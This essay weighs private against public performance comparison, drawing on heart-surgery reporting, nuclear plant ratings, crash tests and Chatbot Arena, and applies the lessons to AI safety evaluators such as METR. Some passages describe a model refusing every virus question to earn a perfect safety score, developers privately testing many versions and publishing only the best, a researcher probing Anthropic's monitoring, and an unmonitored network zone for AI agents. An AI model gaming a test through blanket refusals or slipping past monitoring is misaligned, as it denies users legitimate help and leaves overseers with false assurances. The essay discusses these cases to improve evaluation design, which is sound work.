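The best-known case of comparison helping professionals improve began in 1986, when the federal agency that ran Medicare published death rates for 5,500 hospitals. Likosky (2012), in *Lessons learned from the northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group*, recounts that heart surgeons also got letters that gave their own patients' death rates and implied that they would have to improve to keep being paid. Surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont thought the figures ignored how sick their patients were. In 1987, to prove the agency wrong, they began pooling their own data on coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery.

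One of the founders told Sipkoff, in *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care*, that they had found the agency more right than wrong. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that death rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% across hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% across surgeons, even after adjustment for patients' risk.

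In 1990 and 1991 the group gave surgeons feedback on their results, trained hospital teams in quality improvement and sent them to watch each other work. *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (1996) reports 74 fewer deaths than expected among the next 6,488 patients, a 24% reduction. Three times a year, each hospital received the region's results, its own results and individual surgeons' results with the names removed. Only 23 surgeons did these operations in the region, so colleagues could probably guess some of the names.

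On the visits, a team watched from another hospital's operating room and noted where the nurses stood, where the drugs were and how the anaesthetist worked. Afterwards the visitors described what they had seen, without criticising it. During one visit, a heart-lung machine operator noticed that patients' blood counts varied during surgery and suggested that this might affect their survival. The group's data confirmed it, and the hospitals set a limit on how low the count could go. Members also found that some hospitals kept patients on aspirin until the operation, against the usual advice, with no sign of harm. The other hospitals then did the same.

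Iribarne and colleagues can't tell which part of the programme reduced deaths. A trial in Quebec suggests that feedback alone wasn't responsible. In *Administrative Data Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment*, Beck, Richard and colleagues randomly assigned 76 hospitals to receive a confidential report on their heart-attack care either immediately or 14 months later. The report compared each hospital with the provincial average, with similar hospitals and with a target. Four to ten months after the first reports went out, 74% of older patients in the early group were filling prescriptions for beta-blockers, compared with 76% in the group still waiting. Both figures had risen by about ten percentage points since 1999–2000, so without a control group, the reports might have appeared to cause the improvement. However, the reports were a one-off, and their data were already two years old.

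A later programme combined results with teamwork training and coaching for surgeons. *Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG* reports that deaths after bypass surgery were 61.7% lower afterwards, but it only compared deaths before and after the programme. Together with the Quebec trial, this makes me think the visits and training helped more in New England than the scores did. Surgeons could see from their scores that they had a problem, but it was on the visits that they found practices to copy.

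Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues) reports that in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of results, the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994. That was about as much as in northern New England and New York over similar periods. But *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) reports that between 1994 and 1999, patients' odds of dying were 21% lower in regions with public reporting or organised improvement programmes than in the rest of the country. The study combined the two kinds of programme, so it can't show whether the public needed to see the results.

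The New England model may also be hard to copy. Mark Chassin, a former New York State health commissioner, put its chance of working in New York at "about as close to zero as you can get". He blamed the number of institutions, the egos and the competition.

### Ontario tries both

Ontario's bypass surgeons had no performance reporting in 1991–1993, confidential reporting in 1994–1998, and public reporting in 1999–2001. *Public versus private institutional performance reporting*, by Guru, Fremes and colleagues, covers 67,693 patients across the three periods. The risk-adjusted death rate within 30 days was 29% lower in the confidential period than before reporting began, and it fell no further in the public period.

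This is the strongest evidence that private comparison can be enough. Deaths in hospital also fell faster in Ontario than elsewhere in Canada during the confidential years, while readmission rates, which the reports didn't cover, stayed the same. But confidential reporting came first and may have prompted the easiest improvements, leaving less room for improvement after publication. A public report in 1994 might have worked just as well. Guru and colleagues also limit their conclusion to a public health system in which hospitals hardly compete for patients.

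Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, ran a randomised trial of publishing hospitals' results. They invited 86 Ontario hospital organisations, and all agreed to take part although the public would see their results. One group's report card came out in January 2004 and the other's in September 2005. The cards covered 12 measures of heart-attack care and six of heart-failure care. More than 100 television, radio and newspaper stories reported the first group's results.

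Publication made little difference to the care the cards measured. The early group's overall score for heart attack care rose by 1.5 percentage points more than the late group's (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1), and its score for heart failure care rose by 0.6 points more (−4.5 to 5.7). The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 2.5 points lower in the early group, a large difference that only just reached statistical significance. Deaths were one of many secondary outcomes, and it is hard to see how the cards could have saved so many lives while barely changing the care they measured.

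Most of the hospitals started at least one improvement project in response, according to MDedge's *Report Cards Don't Improve Cardiac Care*, so activity was a poor guide to results. This is a reason for caution about the Wisconsin survey, although the low scorers' results there did improve later. The Ontario cards were also a weaker form of publicity, because they described care from 1999 to 2001 and appeared only once. The American College of Cardiology's *Enhanced Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment* (2010) adds that the news coverage may have spurred the late group too, which would have hidden part of the effect.

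The trial doesn't show that private reports work as well as public ones, because the late group had no report of either kind during most of the test. Together with the Quebec trial, it shows that a single report based on old data does little, whether it is public or private.

### What the reviews add

Systematic reviews haven't settled whether public reporting improves care. According to American Medical News (2012), a 2008 review of 45 studies found that public reports led hospitals to do more improvement work, but found little evidence that care became safer or more effective. Health Quality Ontario's *How has public reporting made a difference ten years on* cites a later review that concluded that public reporting does lead to improvement. Health Quality Ontario attributes the improvement to publication combined with other efforts, such as giving doctors data on their peers.

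Feedback to professionals also has a mixed record. The systematic review *Which strategies support the effective use of clinical practice guidelines* describes a programme that gave breast surgeons reports on their own performance but failed to change established habits. In an Australian and New Zealand heart-surgery database, structured feedback brought no significant improvement, partly because few surgeons took part and performance was already high.

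Averages across all hospitals may miss the effect on the weakest ones. New York began publishing death rates for bypass surgery in 1989. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that deaths among older patients fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, quote Chassin's account that almost all the hospitals that responded were ones the state had named as unusually bad. Mediocre hospitals had the same detailed data and mostly didn't use it. According to *'Managed competition'* (1997), Chassin also credited peer pressure and the health department's work with particular hospitals, so naming wasn't the only thing pushing the worst hospitals to change.

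Scotland tried something close to a no-ranking promise. From 1984 it published hospitals' results but stated that they were not a league table, and it designed the reports to avoid harming reputations. Bevan and Hamblin describe evaluations that found hospital staff rarely used the reports. The lack of a ranking can't fully explain this, because the reports were also hard to read and based on poor data.

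### Bristol

The worst outcome of a private comparison is that a weak performer sees it and carries on as before. This happened in children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. British heart surgeons sent counts of their operations and patient deaths to a national register run by their professional society. The register concealed the hospitals' identities before combining the figures, and each hospital could compare its own results with the national figures.

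A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have been expected at a typical English unit. Bristol's death rate for this age group was about twice the rate elsewhere.

Bristol's surgeons could see that their results were poor. They blamed the small number of cases and unusually sick patients, and expected to improve with experience. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, collected his own figures and raised concerns with its managers from 1990. The Department of Health had designated Bristol as one of a few centres for heart surgery on babies, so it had a reason to ask for the unit's death rate and the power to withdraw the designation. The people who compiled the register could presumably have identified Bristol in the returns before they removed the names,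 but their job was to produce statistics.

The inquiry concluded that Bristol had plenty of data and that nobody outside the hospital was responsible for acting on it. The health department, the surgeons' professional college and the hospital's own management each assumed monitoring was somebody else's job.

I think the lack of a responsible body was the main failure. People who knew the hospital's identity had enough information to investigate, and naming it publicly would not have given any of them a duty to do so. But anonymity made the failure last longer. Parents and the doctors who referred children to Bristol had the strongest reasons to act, and they could have chosen another hospital without anyone's permission. Bevan and Hamblin attribute the length of the English hospital scandals that emerged in 1998 to a belief that professionals would always put patients first. A register that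 relies on surgeons to respond to their own bad results depends on the same belief.

### The nuclear industry's private ratings

American nuclear operators built a private system that puts much more pressure on weak performers. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant roughly every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the heads of the other nuclear companies at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums.

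An executive whose plant gets a poor rating therefore faces a higher bill and embarrassment in front of the people whose opinions they probably value most. The companies also have a reason to press the weakest among them to improve, since a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to shut down the rest. Helping each other does them little competitive harm because most of them historically sold electricity in separate territories.

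Even so, peer pressure took years to work at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly criticised its management during the 1980s, but the company changed little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Safety at American plants improved a great deal over the following decades, but the regulator was inspecting them and publishing its findings throughout, so the private ratings can't be given all the credit.

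### What private comparison would need among AI developers

INPO's ratings go to people who can put pressure on a plant's managers. Wisconsin's private reports went only to the hospitals, and METR's private reports in 2026 were closer to that arrangement. An evaluator could add some pressure by sending results to the company's board as well as its safety team, or by letting participants see each other's scores. Neither would break a promise not to rank companies publicly, though a company might resist sharing scores with other participants almost as strongly as publication.

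AI developers have started to do something like New England's site visits. A METR researcher spent weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Elm could also copy safeguards that its competitors have described publicly. But the New England surgeons let rivals into their operating rooms, while participants at FAR.AI's workshop resisted sharing even much less than that.

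Competition may be the biggest obstacle. Private comparison worked best in Ontario, where hospitals hardly competed, and among surgeons separated by mountains. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world, and a company that helps a laggard catch up may lose business to it. But they share some of the nuclear industry's exposure, since a disaster caused by one developer could bring restrictions on all. That gives the leaders a reason to care about Elm's internal agents, but perhaps not a strong enough one to teach Elm how to build a better product.

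Repeated evaluations are easier to arrange, and a company that expects METR to return has a reason to work on its weaknesses. The measurements also have to be credible, or a company will dismiss them as Bristol's surgeons did. AI developers and evaluators have no agreed measure comparable to deaths in heart surgery.

The most serious gap is the one Bristol exposed. FAR.AI could not require a fix when a developer dismissed a serious jailbreak. AI developers have no mutual insurer that charges more for a bad safety rating. The European Commission could act against a weak performer, but a confidential evaluator has no general duty to report one to the Commission.

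An evaluator could close part of the gap by contract. Suppose it privately gives Elm its score of 20, sends the same result to Elm's board and tests again after six months. If Elm still scores below 40, the evaluator tells a regulator with legal powers, but not the public. Elm keeps its reputation as long as it improves, so it might accept this more readily than a table that names it. But the contract would have to prevent Elm from withdrawing between the two tests, so it couldn't include the silent exit that METR offered.

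## Does public ranking improve safety or only the score?

Public results put pressure on weak performers, but defenders of confidentiality argue that companies respond by trying to raise their scores, which they can sometimes do without improving safety. There is evidence that some hospitals have avoided patients who are difficult to treat, some carmakers have strengthened only the part of the car that the tester hits, and some AI developers have entered several versions of a model and published only the best result.

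### Turning away the sickest patients

Suppose a hospital performs bypass surgery on 900 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. Its overall death rate is 1.9%. If it stops operating on the sick patients, the rate falls to 1%, though its surgeons have not improved and the sick patients may do worse without surgery.

States that publish death rates adjust them for how sick the patients were, which should remove the advantage of avoiding sick patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons doctors might avoid them anyway. Doctors can see risks that the state's database doesn't record. A weak surgeon may do nearly as well as a strong one on healthy patients, so treating only those hides the difference. And a surgeon who does few operations may fear a run of bad luck more than they value a run of good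 luck.

Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to test whether doctors did this. New York's public reports on bypass surgery covered hospitals from December 1990 and individual surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania's covered both from November 1992. The study compared changes in those two states with changes in all other states, and used patients' hospital costs and days in hospital over the previous year to measure how sick they had been.

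Most earlier studies counted only patients who had surgery, so they couldn't show what happened to anyone a surgeon turned away. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.8 million elderly people admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 4% to 5% less sick than expected from the trend in other states. Heart attack patients showed no such change. They became slightly more likely to have bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share having angioplasty fell by at least 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 8.8%. Readmissions for heart failure in this sicker group rose by about two points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in the group rose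 by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and did not change significantly in another.

When the researchers counted only bypass patients, as earlier studies had, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attribute this to healthier patients, not better surgery. One benefit of publication was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. But the study concludes that the reports left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. It covers at most the first four years, so it would have missed slower improvements in surgeons' skills. It also judged illness by past hospital use, a cruder measure than a medical record.

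### New York and Michigan

New York also publishes death rates for angioplasty. *Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions* (2005) compared 69,048 patients there with 11,374 in Michigan, which had no public reporting. Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, made up 2.56% of the Michigan group but 0.38% of the New York group. The in-hospital death rate was 1.54% in Michigan and 0.83% in New York. The difference in death rates disappeared after adjustment for patients' other illnesses.

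New York's apparent lead therefore came from a difference in patients. According to the study, fear of a bad public score may explain that difference, but the two states may also differ in many other ways.

New York then provided a better test by leaving shock patients out of its published figures, on trial from 2006 and permanently from 2008. Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* describes two studies of what followed. Among New York's heart attack patients in shock, the share who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%. After adjustment, these patients were 28% more likely to get the procedure than before, compared with a 9% increase in four other states. Their in-hospital death rate fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, although it fell elsewhere too.

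Doctors in New York treated more patients in shock once those patients no longer counted in the published figures. This is the strongest evidence that publication had kept some of them from treatment. New York still treated fewer of these patients than other states did. The exclusion may also have created a new way to manage the score, as doctors began doing more of a heart test that could qualify a patient as being in shock and so keep that patient out of the figures.

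A later comparison was more favorable to New York. By 2011 Michigan's hospitals were working together to improve their results without public reporting. *Collaborative quality improvement vs public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention* (2015) found that New York still treated fewer high-risk patients, but that its patients' odds of dying in hospital were 28% lower than those of similar patients in Michigan. The study could match patients only on recorded information, so it wouldn't have corrected for the difference if New York's doctors were avoiding patients whose risks the records missed.

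### Whether the sick lost out

Other researchers dispute that New York's reports harmed sick patients. Peterson and colleagues, who found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than nationally, also looked for signs that patients had lost access. The share of elderly New Yorkers who went to another state for the operation fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, and bypass patients were becoming higher-risk.

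The first two findings are compatible with those of Dranove and colleagues, who also found more bypass surgery overall and no large drop among the sickest patients. The third is harder to reconcile with their results, though the two studies covered different years and measured risk differently. Surgeons' own accounts support the critics. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

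Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, studied New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. The state flags hospitals whose death rates are significantly above or below the average. In the year after a first high-mortality flag, a hospital did about five fewer bypass operations a month, or roughly a tenth. The drop was among lower-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients didn't change. Risk-adjusted death rates at these hospitals had averaged 3.8% before the flag and fell by 1.2 percentage points.

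These hospitals evidently didn't improve their scores by turning away the sickest patients. Some of the improvement may have been luck, because a hospital flagged after an unusually bad year would probably improve even without reform. The data also begin just after New York's first report, so they can't show whether surgeons became more cautious when publication started.

Even where doctors did fewer procedures, patients as a group may not have suffered. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) found that 37.7% of elderly heart attack patients in three states with public reporting had angioplasty in 2010, compared with 42.7% in nearby states without it. Overall death rates were no different. Some of the missing procedures may have been unnecessary, or harm to some patients may have offset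 benefits to others.

The scores also reflected real differences between hospitals. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a study of 31 New York hospitals found that patients could greatly reduce their risk of dying by choosing a top performer, but there was no real evidence that they used the ratings to do so. Surgeons with poor results were more likely to leave the profession, and part of the improvement may have come from their departure.

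An AI developer can't choose an evaluator's questions, but its model can refuse to answer them. If a test counts only dangerous answers, a model that refuses every question about viruses gets a perfect score, even though it can't help a doctor who asks about them. The evaluator can prevent this by also asking harmless questions on the same subjects and publishing how often the model refuses them. Similarly, critics of New York's surgery report cards wanted researchers to count the patients who never had surgery.

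### The untested side of the car

In 2012, IIHS, the American insurers' crash tester, introduced a harder frontal test that hit cars only on the driver's side. Every car has a driver, but many trips have no front passenger. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for driver protection. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The passenger-side crash pushed the RAV4's structure 13 inches further inward than the driver-side crash had, and the door opened.

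Engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue were built differently on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side. The other three cars held up about equally well on both sides. One of them, the Buick Encore, lost its good rating only because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

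Drivers were better protected, so the public score had improved safety, but only on the side the test covered. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, though it hoped they would eventually protect both sides equally. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

The institute began testing the passenger's side in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result there to win the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. In one later round, five of seven newly tested small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. That was far better than the earlier one in seven, though the rounds covered different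 models. Among eight midsize SUVs, the Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee still earned only marginal ratings, according to autoevolution.

Publicity thus helped create the gap and probably helped close it. Testers can also make such gaps less likely from the start. Mays, writing for Cars.com, notes that IIHS picks a side at random for its roof-strength test, so makers have to reinforce both. In an older frontal test, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V did about equally well on each side, which IIHS explains by noting that many cars are sold worldwide and have to pass a similar test in countries where the driver sits on the right.

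An AI evaluator can do the equivalent by drawing questions at random from a large hidden set and welcoming other evaluators that test the same danger differently. Otherwise, a developer could pass by blocking only the attacks it expects.

### Twenty-seven private attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by scores calculated from millions of user votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The scores mostly measure what people like, not what is safe, but developers could manipulate a safety ranking just as they can manipulate this one.

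Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model under false names before choosing which one to release. The public never saw the other versions' scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the same three months.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest one probably reflects good luck. If the typical error in a score is 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good models would be about 20 points too high on average.

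Singh and colleagues also argue that developers with more models on the site collect more user requests that they can use for training. In their experiment, a model trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its contests on a related test, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without any. The model gained little on other tasks, so training on Arena data is another form of designing to the test.

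Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its operators. Arena rejected much of the analysis. It replied that any developer could test several versions, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also objected that the related test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an automated judge instead of human voters.

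The two sides disagreed most about how much developers gained. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested 50 to 100 points, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of versions needed. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that this gain depends on how widely the simulation spreads the models' scores. The note also separates luck from real differences in quality, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in.

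If we count only the effect of luck, Arena's estimate seems closer to the truth, because new votes on the released model correct a lucky start. But Arena didn't address the complaint about secrecy in its reply. The programmer Simon Willison objected that developers could still enter dozens of models and publish only the winner's score. He added that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well each company builds its models.

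A separate dispute arose because the Llama 4 model that Meta had entered wasn't the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena added the public version to the site and promised to update its rules.

Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants its score listed before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test. But the site's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw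 them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

In this case, the public ranking gave developers a reason to choose their best result, and confidentiality let them do so by keeping their other results secret. That makes it difficult to simply favour either public rankings or confidentiality. Publishing every attempt would remove the opportunity to select results, while publishing no ranking would remove most of the reward for doing so. A public table that allows private trials needs to limit their number, or at least report it beside each score. A similar problem arises even with a single attempt if developers can withdraw without this being disclosed.

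### Scores too close to put in order

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model on Arena. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap means users would prefer the higher-scoring model only about 52% of the time. Arena replied that the scores should not be read as different because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a numbered list encourages readers to treat them as different.

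A safety test has the same problem. Suppose three developers' models each answer 200 questions, and the evaluator counts the safe answers. The last column gives a rough 95% range for how each model would do on a very large number of similar questions.

| Safe answers | Score | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 80% to 90% |
| 164 of 200 | 82% | 77% to 87% |
| 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

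The standard error of the gap between the top two is

√(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.82 × 0.18/200) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

The measured gap is three points. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about 4 points in favour of the second developer to about 10 in favour of the first. Two equally safe models would score at least three points apart more than 40% of the time. The evaluator would need about 2,400 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points.

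This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can learn more by examining where they disagree. In the extreme case, the second model fails all 30 questions that the first one fails, plus six more, and the difference just reaches the usual threshold for significance. If instead the second model fails 20 questions that the first passes and passes 14 that the first fails, the evaluator still can't tell which is safer.

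Private attempts make close rankings even less reliable. If the developer at 82% tested ten equally safe versions, each on a new set of 200 questions, its best score would average about 86%. The developer would usually rank above a competitor that scored 85% on its only attempt.

The developer at 40%, however, trails the second developer by 42 points, with a 95% range of about 33 to 51. Chance in the choice of questions could not plausibly explain a gap that large, but a faulty judge or a badly designed test could.

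New York's hospital reports could serve as a model for publishing such a result. The state flags a poor performer without claiming to know the exact order of the rest. Cutler and colleagues found little change at hospitals flagged for low mortality, so naming the best may matter less than naming the worst. An evaluator could likewise name the developer at 40% and report the other two as indistinguishable. Readers would lose almost nothing if the evaluator promised not to rank those two, but a promise that also hid the third developer's name would withhold the test's most reliable finding.

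Flags can also be wrong. If 31 hospitals were all equally good and the state flagged any whose result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it would flag one or two on average. An evaluator comparing only a few AI developers can use a much stricter threshold and retest any company that fails before naming it.

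## Can the public rely on a report whose evidence is withheld?

An evaluator can publish conclusions about a named company while withholding most of the evidence behind them. METR did this in November 2026, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. It published its verdict and said how confident it was.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. If AI does most of the work of building better AI, a company's models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff were inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, and together put in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave six METR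 employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. By that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), while alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

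METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to remove.

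### The terms before and after October

Under its current approach to these assessments, set out on 14 October, METR may tell readers whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The table compares the terms of the Anthropic assessment with those of METR's earlier pilot.

| | Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Anthropic assessment, autumn 2026 |
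|---|---|---|
| Publication | The companies had no veto | Anthropic announced that METR would publish its results |
| Redaction | Each company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Telling readers about redactions | METR mentioned one only if it judged the missing material highly relevant | METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
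| Leaving | A company could leave silently until it approved non-public information for the report | Anthropic announced METR's access two weeks before the work ended, so outsiders would probably have noticed a later withdrawal |
| Comparison | METR tried not to invite comparisons among the four | METR assessed one company |

METR now also discloses limits on its access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review rests solely on one internal company document and is "relatively lightweight". They published it on 20 October but had begun the work under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

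Anthropic redacted nothing when it had the most power over publication, and redacted most of the key evidence under terms that were better for readers. This is probably because the October review assessed an argument in a document, while the November assessment drew on figures that a competitor would want. A reader who knows only an evaluator's terms can't tell how much is missing. An evaluator's right to announce redactions doesn't stop a company from making them, though it makes a heavily redacted report more embarrassing for the company.

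### What readers can learn from a verdict

Readers can be fairly sure that a team of outsiders saw a great deal of internal material and formed a particular view. They can also check part of the result by tracking the benchmark scores of released models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the measured progress of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

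The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to check, because it depends on what happened inside the company. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another scientist might interpret the same evidence differently but cannot see it. Cotra argued for transparency on the grounds that readers should be able to interpret evidence for themselves.

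Withholding evidence becomes a bigger problem when people build on a report's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The extrapolation rests partly on METR having seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on that point. With access to it, an outside specialist might have spotted a bottleneck that METR missed.

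According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.) Nobody without similar access can repeat METR's assessment. Readers also have to assume that Anthropic showed METR everything relevant, since a redaction notice covers only what the evaluator saw.

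How much a verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how much they trust the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. An honest evaluator reaches the right verdict nine times in ten, and a captured one, which serves the company's interests, always approves. If the reader sees a 30% chance that the evaluator is captured, adequate safeguards win approval 93% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) and inadequate ones 37% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3). After an approval, the chance that the safeguards are adequate is

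0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37) ≈ 72%.

After a favorable report, a reader who fully trusted the evaluator would be 90% confident that the safeguards are adequate. A reader with doubts would be less confident. But a critical report makes the reader 90% confident that the safeguards are inadequate, with or without full trust, because a captured evaluator would never have published one. Doubts about independence therefore weaken favorable reports far more than critical ones.

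The acceleration finding is hard to classify as either, because it is alarming for safety, but a company that sells AI might not mind customers hearing that its models are improving twice as fast. Anthropic told the UK Parliament that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

METR's companion paper was less favorable to Anthropic. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, it also called it "plausible" that the true one exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less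 than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Secrets, attacks and embarrassment

A company might withhold evidence because competitors could copy it, because attackers could use it, or because it makes the company look bad. The first two can be good reasons for secrecy, while critics of confidentiality worry about the third. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for the November redactions, which is believable because a list of which experiments had sped up training would be valuable to any competitor.

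One fact can belong to all three categories. Suppose Elm's monitoring software doesn't check anything its AI agents do in one part of the company's network. An attacker could exploit the gap, a competitor could learn how Elm arranges its systems, and Elm's customers would be appalled. Elm's lawyers could truthfully cite either security or commercial confidentiality as the reason for removing the passage, and a reader couldn't tell that it would also have embarrassed the company.

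The unflattering details that became public in November count somewhat in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it presumably allowed METR to describe the difference between its private and public estimates. It probably would not have done so if its policy were to delete whatever embarrassed it. But readers see only the embarrassing details that were left in, and a company could allow small ones while removing a large one.

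An evaluator that has seen the full text could sort the redactions into the three categories itself instead of passing on the company's description. It could also state in one sentence whether the missing evidence would leave readers more or less worried, which would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

Giving every redaction a reason and a review date would also help. Details of an attack lose most of their value once the company fixes the weakness, and a training technique may be common knowledge in two years, but a bad safety result stays embarrassing for much longer. At the review date, a company that still refused to release details of an old, repaired weakness would need to explain why.

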